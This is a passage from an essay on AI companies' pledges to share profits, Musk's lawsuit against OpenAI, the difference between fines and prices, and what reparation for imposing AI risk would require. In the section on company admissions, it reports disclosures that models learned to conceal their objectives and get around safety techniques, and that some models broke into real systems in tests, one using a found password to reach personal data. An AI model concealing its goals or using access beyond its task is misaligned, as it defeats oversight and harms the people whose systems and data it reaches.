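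- The duty to consider only the mission does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying.
- A document that OpenAI has not published defines some of the safety committee's powers.
- OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.
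- The Foundation's warrant rewards a steep rise in the share price, which could tempt the safety committee to favor speed.

*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that the company's board also decides for itself which of its directors count as independent. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to assert control in November 2023 by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. That episode supports Weissman's practical point, since the board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last.

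### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the fullest test of whether a private person can hold OpenAI to its original purpose. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves. By the trial, his main claims were breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

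Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board.

Musk first had to show that there was a charitable trust to enforce. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion before trial, but she refused, partly because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. Musk maintained that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

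Musk also had to show that he was entitled to sue. In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he wasn't because he had given the cash through an intermediary, and that even a direct donor would have no right to sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge found in January 2026 that the use of an intermediary did not bar him from suing, and let the case go to trial.

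Musk lost because of the three-year limit on suing for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the three years had begun long before he sued, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

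The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, denied that the outcome was a technicality and said that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal had been publicly reported.

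The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Time limits make this especially hard when an organization changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have no breach to prove, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to sue. Musk could at least point to his donations and pay for years of litigation. Ruth gave OpenAI nothing, so she would probably have failed at the outset.

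### How a pledge can fail without a breach

A company can also meet the literal terms of its promise and still deliver very little. Outsiders can look for a sign of each kind of failure.

| How it fails | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The company amends the promise | OpenAI reserved the right to change its structure in 2019 and dropped the caps in 2025 | A new charter, a shareholder vote or altered wording on the company's website |
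| The board never uses its discretion | Anthropic's board may add shares to its fund but does not have to | The share price passes a milestone and later filings show no new shares for the fund |
| New shares dilute the public's stake | A foundation keeps all its shares while the company issues many more | The foundation's percentage falls although its number of shares does not |
| Profits go elsewhere | A company licenses its AI cheaply to a firm that never signed the pledge | Use of the AI grows much faster than the signatory's profit |
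| The money buys the company's own products | A retraining grant pays for ChatGPT subscriptions | Grants that arrive as product credits, or recipients who have to buy from the company |
| A government cannot collect | A company ignores a tax bill and the state backs down | Unpaid judgments, or exemptions that benefit one company |

It will be easy to check how Anthropic's board uses its discretion. On December 4 the share price came within a dollar of the first milestone, but it has to stay above the milestone for months, so the board could not add any shares before the spring of 2027. Even if the price meets this condition, the board can decline to add shares, because it has not promised to do so.

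Dilution has already reduced the OpenAI Foundation's stake from 26% to roughly 22.5% in 2026, but the stake's value has risen from $130 billion to about $192 billion at OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion. Dilution costs the Foundation money if the company sells new shares for less than they are worth or gives too many away, so the stake's value matters as well as its percentage.

Grants can be harder to judge. Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI may favor unemployment programs that teach people to use ChatGPT, and may avoid safety research that would expose expensive faults in its own models. Learning to use ChatGPT might help a jobseeker, so a grant that increases OpenAI's sales is not necessarily a sham. But if a $10 million grant returned $4 million to the company in subscriptions, only the other $6 million could plausibly count as a net payment by the company and its charity.

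A government's weakness matters most for the largest promises, because a company that defied the courts, as O'Keefe and colleagues feared, could be far richer than the state trying to collect. A yearly profit of $2 trillion would be roughly six times California's state budget. According to the preamble to California's memorandum, OpenAI already brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year. Such benefits give a state reason to bargain gently, though they have no bearing on whether a charity got a fair deal.

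### Flexibility and stronger designs

Nobody knows what people will need from AI companies in 20 years, so the companies can reasonably object to demands for rigid terms. A fund that could pay only for retraining would be useless after an engineered outbreak. Anthropic made a similar argument for the form of its fund.

Old charities show that rigid terms can go wrong. In 1851 Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St. Louis, left a third of his estate to help poor travelers going to settle the American West. Money remained after the wagon trains stopped, and a court later allowed the trustees to help other travelers in need, but the money never went back to Mullanphy's heirs. A company can likewise leave the uses of a fund open while giving up the power to withhold the money.

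An irrevocable transfer would do the most to secure Anthropic's pledge. If Anthropic gave the shares to a separate charity while it was solvent, its board could not take them back, and its creditors generally could not claim them if it later failed. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in this way, but most of its directors had a second role at the company, so ownership alone is not enough. Independent trustees would not have this conflict if the company could not choose or dismiss them.

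Escrow suits a promise with a clear trigger. An outside agent holds the shares and releases them on a fixed date, or when the share price passes a milestone, so the board has no decision to make. This would work well for Anthropic's extra 2% contributions but badly for a promise to pay "when AGI arrives", because the company and the agent could argue for years about whether AGI had arrived.

A statute could go further than any voluntary arrangement. It could bind every developer in a country, set payment dates and let anyone exposed to the risk sue, so Ruth would no longer depend on an attorney general. But a later legislature can repeal it, and courts may struggle to collect from foreign companies. People abroad could sue only if the law gave them that right too.

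Anthropic has not yet published how its fund will work, so it could still adopt most of the private safeguards. It could transfer the 847 million shares to independent trustees, require them to pay out at least 5% of their value each year, and give recipients the right to sue over a missed payment. At the December 4 morning price, the trustees would have to distribute about $4.8 billion in the first year.

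## Whether paying buys permission to go on

Even if independent trustees had to pay out $4.8 billion a year from Anthropic's fund, the company might come to treat the payments as the cost of continuing to endanger people. Paying the cabin's owner does not entitle Feinberg's hiker to break in again next winter. An AI developer that keeps releasing dangerous models, and pays each time, is more like someone who breaks in every winter and leaves money for the owner.

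### Fines and fees

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the political philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes a fine, which expresses moral disapproval, from a fee, which is simply a price. Parking meters charge a fee, so a driver who pays one has done nothing wrong and may come back every day. But a driver who gets a ticket for parking in a space for disabled people has done something wrong and should not park there tomorrow, so a rich driver who treats the ticket as an expensive parking fee has misunderstood it.

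The legal scholar Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) draws a similar distinction in law. According to a summary by Living Economics, an educational website, a person's costs jump when she crosses into forbidden conduct, and this jump disappears if the law replaces sanctions with prices. Most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable penalty, so choosing the right standard may matter more than setting the exact penalty.

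The wide disagreement over how dangerous AI is favors sanctions over charges. If regulators charged a company for each unit of risk and underestimated the risk 100-fold, the company would pay 1% of what it should. A ban on releasing models that fail a safety test would need a good test, but the penalty would only have to be large enough to make companies obey.

### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as a right to a house or to clean air.

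| Rule | When someone else may take the entitlement | What it would mean for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Only if the holder agrees, at a price the holder accepts | A company needs permission from the people it endangers |
| Liability rule | Whenever the taker pays a price that a public body sets | A company may go ahead if it pays an official charge |
| Inalienability | Never by sale, even if the holder is willing | No company may buy the right to impose the risk |

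The same house can come under all three. Its owner can turn down a private buyer, the government can take it for a road at an official price, and a court may refuse to recognize a sale the owner made while drunk.

The AI companies' pledges satisfy none of these rules. They come closest to a liability rule, but a liability rule has a court or government set the price, and Anthropic chose its own 5%. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies objected to this kind of arrangement in Gamboa (2026), *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. DeVaan said that AI companies cannot be responsible for their own regulation or "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is", which the public has to decide.

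### Why nobody can bargain with billions of people

A property rule would give Ruth the most protection, because she could refuse. Calabresi and Melamed explained why such a rule can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. They imagined a town that wants to turn 1,000 parcels of land into a park. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the townspeople would pay up to $10 million. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to get a larger share of the gain, the total price exceeds $10 million and the town gets no park.

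The problem would be far worse for AI. Suppose a company would pay $1 trillion for permission to build a system, which is about $120 for each person on Earth. If each person could block the project, a thousand people who demanded $1 billion each would use up the whole sum. Young children could not make a valid agreement.

Ruth also could not sell permission only for herself. If she accepted $120 and her neighbor Paul refused, the company could not build a system that endangered her and left him safe. A property rule could therefore work only through a collective decision, such as the majority consent that Häggström asks for.

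### The case for a price

Under a liability rule, a public body sets the price, so nobody can hold out for more. The rule also tests whether an activity is worth the damage it causes. If a factory has to pay for all the damage from its smoke and can still make a profit, the smoke is probably worth tolerating. Otherwise, the factory will close or find a cleaner method. *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (Goodin 1994) begins with the idea behind this argument, that people do too much of something when others bear part of the cost. Charges are especially useful when some firms can reduce harm more cheaply than others, since those firms will reduce it most.

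Calabresi and Melamed thought accidents called for a liability rule because drivers can't negotiate with everyone they might hit. But a thief knows whose property he wants and could make an offer, so they argued that the law should punish him by more than the value of what he took, even if thieves were always caught and made to pay that value in full. Otherwise anyone could take property without the owner's consent as long as they paid for it.

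An AI developer has something in common with both. It knows in advance that it will endanger nearly everyone, but it cannot make a separate deal with each person. If efficiency were all that mattered, an official price might be the best available rule for a small risk. At $14.2 million per statistical life, imposing a one-in-100,000 risk of death on each of 340 million Americans would cost about $48 billion, which a very rich company might be able to pay.

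For a 1% risk, the same method gives $48 trillion. Calabresi and Melamed observed that when a price would be so high that nobody would pay it, forbidding the harm is more efficient than calculating the price. So even the economic argument supports a ban on large risks, unless the AI would benefit the public more than its profits reflect. In that case, the reason to allow it would be that benefit, regardless of what the company paid.

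### The case against a price

The objection from rights is that allowing a company to impose a risk if it pays a set price lets it decide for other people. Ruth may value her last years with her sister at far more than the amount in an official table, just as a landowner may sincerely refuse $10,000 for the house where he grew up. A liability rule treats both as if they were only holding out for more money. Nozick's worry that the taker keeps the whole gain when no one bargains over the price also applies here. A higher price could give Ruth some of that gain, but it would not restore her power to say no.

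Calabresi and Melamed thought some rights should not have a price, even on grounds of efficiency. They wrote that society would not presume to weigh the cost of a rape to the victim against its benefit to the rapist. They also thought it might make sense to forbid people from selling their right to be free of pollution, because later generations could inherit damage they could not reverse. Extinction would be a more extreme case of irreversible damage.

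Defenders of putting a price on risk can reply that people already accept one for small risks, such as those from new roads, but this argument is much weaker for a system that might kill everyone.

### The day-care experiment

Putting a price on an act may also change how people think about it. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent came late.

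For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centers and left the other four as a comparison group. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly bill of about $380. The fine ended without explanation at the start of week 17.

| Late arrivals per center each week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
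|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centers that introduced the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. On this account, removing the fine did not bring back the earlier attitude. The other explanation is that parents had feared something worse, such as losing their child's place, and the small fine reassured them that nothing worse would happen. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

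Both explanations could apply to AI. A company might stop seeing the risk as a wrong once it had paid. Or, if a government accepted a modest payment, the company might infer that no tougher response was coming. The second explanation requires no change in moral feelings, so it could apply even to a purely calculating company.

### How reliable the result is

The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough one would reduce lateness. Other researchers have questioned the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. In a 2024 blog post, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, the psychologist Nick Brown found it suspicious that the number of children in each center apparently never changed.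 A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrollment figure per center and does not say that it stayed constant.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment, this time recording each family's delays and arranging things so that Rubinstein could call the managers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reported that lateness rose again in the six centers with a fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. This answers some of the criticism, though a replication by independent researchers would be more convincing.

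Readers of the 2024 post also discussed an online survey that did not find the effect. People who imagined facing a fine for lateness or for underpaying tax said they would behave better, then go back to their old habits once the fine ended. But people may not act as they expect to.

### Does corporate giving make people behave worse?

Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. If it affects companies, a generous pledge could make their staff less careful. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested a version of this idea in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) by hiring more than 1,500 workers. When they introduced corporate giving or similar good works, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. An earlier version of the paper reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers. The job was simple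 online transcription, according to Quartz's *Employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports a survey of full-time American workers in which an employer's good works reduced people's stated intention to lie to it. The workers seemed to feel worse about cheating a company that was doing good.

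The wider research on moral licensing is also unsettled. In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed the evidence in 2019 and concluded that the true effect was probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

None of these experiments studied AI labs. In List and Momeni's experiment, workers cheated the firm that was doing good, whereas the worry about AI is that a firm's staff will put the public at risk. An engineer who has pledged half of her shares to charity might feel entitled to approve a hurried release, or she might feel a stronger duty to be careful. At most, the experiments give a reason to watch for that sense of entitlement.

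### Selling indulgences

In medieval Europe, the Catholic Church sold indulgences, which were supposed to reduce a sinner's punishment after death. Goodin compared them with taxes on pollution, which in his view amount to selling rights to destroy nature. According to *Market Based Solutions*, one of his objections is that the seller is "selling what is not yours to sell". Critics of the Church thought that only God could forgive sins and that the Church therefore had nothing to sell.

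This objection applies strongly to a deal between an AI company and one government. If the United States accepted a 5% stake in OpenAI in return for letting the company take greater risks, it would be selling permission to endanger everyone, including the nurse in Kenya, who never authorized the US government to make that deal on her behalf.

The comparison to indulgences is less fair to payments that reach the people at risk. Indulgence money went to the Church and did nothing for the sinner's victims, whereas a check to Ruth would at least help the person the company had endangered. In official doctrine, an indulgence applied only to sins already committed and forgiven, and gave no license for new ones. A pledge could work similarly if the company offered it as payment for past risks and still had to justify each new model separately.

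### A charge that rises with the risk

Economists have a strong reply to the comparison with indulgences. A well-designed pollution charge makes a factory pay more when it pollutes more, which gives it a reason to pollute less that a fixed gift would not.

Suppose releasing a model six months early would earn a company an extra $100 billion but add a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Under a pledge to give away 5% of its gains, the company would still keep $95 billion, so it would release the model early. Under a charge based on expected deaths, it would owe about $118 billion for the extra risk. Releasing early would then lose it $18 billion, so it would wait. The charge could change the decision even if the government spent the money badly.

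The pledges look more like the fixed gift. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Like Sanders's tax, this proposal would charge careful and reckless companies at the same rate.

A French town's experience suggests that the design of a charge matters. Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents for late pickups from its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. In Haifa, a parent who came 15 minutes late paid the same as one who came an hour late, but the French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort. It had consulted parents beforehand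 and explained how lateness affected the staff, so the rising fine may not account for the whole drop.

A rising charge still lets a company buy as much risk as it can afford. Like punitive damages, it also has a limited effect because a company cannot pay more than it has. A government could combine a charge on small risks with a ban on larger ones, much as the French town combined fines with the threat of exclusion. The charge would encourage companies to reduce even the risks they are allowed to take, and paying would not exempt them from the ban.

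### Signs that a pledge has become a price

A promise to share profits does not show that a company is trying to buy permission. The following would be better evidence:

- **It cites the pledge as a reason to go faster.** A company might argue that the public can accept more risk because it will share in the gains. Saying that AI will cure diseases is a different argument, because that benefit does not depend on the pledge.
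- **It asks for lighter rules in return.** A stake that a company offers only if a government drops a safety requirement is a payment for permission.
- **It answers questions about safety by talking about money.** If someone asks why the company skipped a test, the size of its charitable fund is no answer.
- **It swaps a safety promise for a gift.** A company might announce a large donation while withdrawing a commitment to stop at a certain level of danger.
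- **Officials count the income when they decide whether to enforce a rule.** Here the government has started to treat the payment as a fee, whatever the company intended.

Some evidence counts against this reading of Anthropic's gifts. In June 2026, about a week after urging AI companies to coordinate a way to pause if people risked losing control of the technology, Anthropic announced $350 million for fellowships and economic research, as Gamboa reported. A company that wanted its gifts to buy permission to go on would have little reason to draw attention to the case for stopping. But a company gives up much less by calling for a joint pause than by pausing alone. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had already paid still accepted an expensive delay when a regulator asked for one.

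## Whether payment without acknowledgment is enough

Suppose an AI company sends Ruth $142,000, the price of a 1% risk of death at the official American value of a statistical life. In the letter with the check, the company congratulates her on her share of the AI boom and never mentions any danger. Many philosophers who write about reparation, the repair a wrongdoer owes to the person wronged, would say the company has not yet paid what it owes her for the exposure, though on another view it has.

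### What money leaves out

In "The Morality of Reparation" (1972), the philosopher Bernard Boxill argued that reparation has to include an admission of wrongdoing. A community can help people who have lost their homes in a flood even if no one did wrong, but a wrongdoer has to acknowledge that he is paying because of what he did. Boxill thought that a wrongdoer who repairs the damage without admitting this implies that his victim deserved her treatment, and so still fails to treat her as an equal.

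Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) describes a different loss. People depend on one another to follow shared rules, and a serious wrong damages that trust and the hope that the rules mean anything. Repair requires the wrongdoer to accept responsibility and the rest of the community to back the victim's claim that the rules protected her. Ruth can learn from a check and a cheerful letter that the company has money and would like her to be pleased, but they give her no reason to think that it accepts any limit on what it may do to her.

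In *Making Amends* (2009), Linda Radzik argues that the goal of atonement is reconciliation. Wrongdoers have to give their victims and their communities good reason to trust them again, by changing their conduct and communicating honestly as well as repairing the harm. The victim may still decide not to forgive them.

Richard Swinburne's *Responsibility and Atonement* (1989) divides the work into four parts:

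- **Repentance:** admitting to oneself that the act was wrong and resolving not to repeat it.
- **Apology:** telling the victim so.
- **Reparation:** undoing the harm as far as possible.
- **Penance:** giving something more, at real cost, to show that the apology is serious.

Penance could explain why a company might owe more than the price of the risk. But the extra payment would have to be a sacrifice, and the owners of a fast-growing company may not feel the loss of a few percent of its shares.

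Governments have taken a similar position on the worst wrongs. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) lists five forms of reparation, only one of which is money for losses.

| Form | What it includes | Possible counterpart for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Returning victims to their original situation | Withdrawing a dangerous model, if copies have not spread |
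| Compensation | Money for losses that have a price | Payment for exposure or injury |
| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal and social help | Care for survivors of an AI disaster |
| Satisfaction | Ending the violation, disclosing the truth, apologizing and accepting responsibility | Publishing what the company knew about the danger and admitting its part |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Reforming laws and institutions, and promoting codes of conduct | Binding limits on later models |

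These principles cover gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war. They create no new legal duties, and nobody has established that building a risky AI model is either kind of violation. They are still useful as a checklist, and most of what the AI companies have pledged would fall under compensation at best.

### Japan's Asian Women's Fund

Before and during the Second World War, the Japanese military forced women and girls from Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan, the Dutch East Indies and elsewhere into sexual slavery. Officials called them "comfort women". The issue became widely known in the early 1990s, and in August 1993 the Japanese government expressed remorse and apologized. It accepted moral but not legal responsibility, maintaining that postwar treaties had settled any legal claims. In 1995 it set up the Asian Women's Fund, which asked the Japanese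 public for donations.

Wada (2006), in *The Activities of the Asian Women’s Fund in 1995—2006*, explains what the fund offered each survivor. Wada was its executive director.

| Where she lived | "Atonement money" from donors | Medical and welfare support from the government | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | 2 million yen | 3 million yen | From the prime minister |
| Philippines | 2 million yen | 1.2 million yen | From the prime minister |
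| Netherlands | None | About 3 million yen | Copy of a letter to the Dutch prime minister |

The donors' part was worth almost $17,000, according to the Taipei Times (2007). By September 2002, 285 women in the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan had accepted the fund's offer. So did 79 of an estimated 90 Dutch survivors, for a total of 364 women. In Indonesia, the fund paid for 69 welfare buildings for the elderly but did not pay individual survivors. It did nothing in China or North Korea. Wada acknowledged that more than half of the authenticated victims in the places where the fund worked had not accepted its offer, and called the effort "incomplete".

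Many of those who refused wanted the Japanese state to accept legal responsibility and pay them itself. The government had emphasized that the atonement money did not come from the state, so critics saw it as charity rather than payment of a debt. According to the Korean website Kyeol, outspoken survivors in South Korea denounced the fund while the fund secretly tried to persuade others to take the money. Wada confirms that the fund worked covertly in South Korea and Taiwan, and says it did so because governments and campaigners there opposed it. A woman who accepted in secret got an apology without the public recognition that Walker considers part of repair.

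Japanese leaders also weakened the apology with their later actions. A few days after Japan announced the payments in 1996, Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto visited the Yasukuni Shrine, which honors Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. In 2007, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that there was evidence of the military's coercion. Marguerite Hamer, who headed the committee that ran the Dutch program, said four of the women phoned her and asked, "How could they do this to me again?"

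The fund's defenders have a serious case. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the state gave the fund about 4.8 billion yen, eight times what donors gave, and that successive prime ministers personally signed the letters. According to the Asian Women's Fund, the letters expressed apology, remorse and a determination that such a tragedy would never happen again. One recipient wrote, "I never thought I would receive apologies from the Prime Minister and money". The fund chose that comment for its own statement, preserved in "The World and Japan" Database (2002), but there is no reason to doubt that some women felt this way. According to Akarinohon's encyclopedia entry on the fund, *財団法人女性のためのアジア平和国民基金*, some even preferred citizens' donations, which they took as sincere regret, to money forced out of an unwilling government.

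Hamer thought Japan should take direct legal responsibility, but respected the women who wanted the money because "they are old, and they had such hard lives." LILA Pilipina, a survivors' group in the Philippines, similarly kept demanding compensation from the state while helping any member who decided to apply to the fund. This position seems right, because a person can need money, take it, and still think the payer owes her something else. A high rate of acceptance therefore would not prove that an offer was adequate.

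The survivors' objection to money from someone other than the responsible party also applies to some AI pledges, though the AI companies have done nothing like these crimes and Ruth has not suffered as those women did. At OpenAI, a charity makes the grants while a separate business builds the models. Anthropic's founders will give away their own shares as private donors. Even if every dollar arrived, Ruth could ask what the company itself had accepted responsibility for.

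### Payment without contrition

The legal philosopher John Gardner's account of repair depends much less on admissions. In "What Is Tort Law For?" (2011), he argued that the reasons behind a duty usually survive a failure to perform it. If an emergency stops a father from taking his children to the beach as he promised, his reasons for taking them remain, so he should take them another day or, if that is impossible, do the next best thing. Gardner understood damages in the same way, as the closest the wrongdoer can now come to doing what he should have done.

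On this account, payment can provide much of what is owed, whatever the payer feels. A driver who wrecks someone's car and pays for it resentfully has still given the owner most of what she had a right to. American courts rely on this when they order damages without asking whether the defendant is sorry. The approach suits companies, since it is hard to say what contrition would be in an organization with thousands of employees and shareholders.

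But Gardner's view requires more than payment. The company had at least two reasons not to endanger Ruth without asking: she could die, and the decision was partly hers to make. Both reasons still apply. The company can now come closest to respecting the first by making her safer and compensating her for whatever danger it cannot remove, and the second by giving her a say before it builds the next model.

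Since the same money cannot pay two debts, the company may also have to say that the $142,000 is for the danger and not Ruth's share of AI's gains. This is a much smaller admission than Boxill wanted, because the company can label a payment without expressing regret. The letter Ruth received did not include even this label.

Some philosophers would ask for regret but not an apology when an infringement was justified, as the hiker's was. She can be sorry that the owner lost his chairs, but she would burn them again in the same blizzard, so it would be odd for her to apologize as if she had acted wrongly. A company that believes it is right to build AI could take the same position and write, "We exposed you to a risk of death without your agreement. We believe we had good reason to, and we owe you for it."

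But the company would be judging its own case. If it is wrong about the justification, it owes Ruth an apology and should stop. Even if the two sides never agree about that, the company can admit that the danger exists, that the company creates part of it, and that most people have not consented.

### What the companies have admitted

In announcing the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, Taylor never stated that OpenAI exposes anyone to danger. He described AI resilience as "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which treats the danger as a property of the technology. Anthropic, in its fund announcement, gave job instability as its example of harm and counted its own safety research as a public benefit. That research may be valuable, but it is mainly the care Anthropic owes to the people its work puts at risk.

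Eight days later, Anthropic described the danger to investors in much stronger terms. It warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, picked out two more passages:

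- Models may "advance more rapidly" than the company's ability to develop and apply safety measures.
- Four of its models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

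These disclosures are serious, but they are a poor substitute for an acknowledgment to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that companies that sell shares have to disclose what could hurt the investment. Anthropic therefore told investors that a failure to keep safety measures up to date "could adversely affect our business". The warning was for people deciding whether to buy stock, though Ruth would bear the danger too.

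Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic brought up existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which makes it easy to leave out who creates the risk. There is a similar gap in Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the present moment "inevitable" and writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". His company is one of those doing the handing. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic was more direct, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

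| Document | Intended readers | Danger | Source of the danger, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation commitment, 2025 | The public | Unspecified "risks" | AI |
| Anthropic's fund announcement, 2026 | The public | Instability for workers | AI |
| Anthropic's risk factors, 2026 | Investors | Catastrophe or extinction | Advanced AI, possibly including Anthropic's models |

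Anthropic can't fairly be accused of hiding the danger, since Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported. But the company has not connected that danger to the money. It comes closest on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it accepts a duty to weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" against its stockholders' interests. The words "our conduct" at least name the company as the one acting. But a duty to weigh people's interests is weaker than a debt, because a director can weigh Ruth's interests and then decide against her.

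Lawyers would probably advise against a plainer admission, since victims could use it in court. That drawback is real but smaller than it seems, because anyone who sues Anthropic can already quote its risk factors. Legislatures could reduce it further by protecting companies that acknowledge imposing a risk, much as many American states already stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of malpractice.

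### Making amends for an act still going on

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in advanced AI development. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). If either company had apologized then, it would have been apologizing for something it was preparing to do again.

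Most theories of reparation assume that the wrong is over, or that ending it comes first. Swinburne's account of repentance includes a resolve not to repeat the wrong, and the UN principles count "cessation of continuing violations" as part of satisfaction. If a company is wrong to keep building dangerous models, it cannot finish making amends while it continues, however much it pays. It can still pay for the danger it has already created, and should not delay because its amends would be incomplete.

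If continuing is justified, a promise to stop would be a mistake, and the company needs something else to offer. An ambulance station that wakes its neighbors every night cannot promise silence. But it can admit that the noise is its own, pay for thicker windows, keep the sirens off on empty streets and accept a limit from the town council. The neighbors then know what to expect and whom to hold to it. An AI developer could make a similar undertaking about its future conduct, although the people it endangers have far more to lose than sleep. To be credible, it would need most of the following:

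1. **A stopping point.** The company would name the test results or level of danger at which it would stop training or releasing models. A promise to stop only if every rival does costs nothing while any rival continues. A company may have good reasons for such a condition, since stopping alone might achieve little, but it should state the condition in advance so that outsiders can tell when it applies.
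2. **A rule for when measurement fails.** Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline" as they get better at concealment. A limit that depends on those measurements would then become weaker just as it became more important. The company could promise to treat the lack of a reliable test as a failed test, and let outside evaluators decide whether the test was reliable.
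3. **Disclosure to the people at risk.** Under the UN principles, victims can ask for information about what caused their situation. An AI company could publish its risk estimates and serious incidents in a form meant for the public, so that Ruth would not have to read 90 pages of warnings to investors.
4. **A penalty larger than the gain.** Suppose a company could make $100 billion by breaking its limit and had a 50% chance of getting caught. It would have to stand to lose more than $200 billion for the breach to be a bad bet. Forfeiting shares worth as much as Anthropic's whole fund, about $97 billion in early December, would deter only breaches worth less than about $48 billion.
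5. **Outside consent to changes.** OpenAI cannot end its safety agreement with California without the state's permission. The same protection could apply to a stopping point, preferably with a role for people outside the United States.
6. **Support for a law that binds rivals too.** Guarantees of non-repetition can include changing the laws that allowed a violation. If a company says that it cannot stop because others would overtake it, it can show that it means this by supporting a legal limit that would stop them all, itself included.

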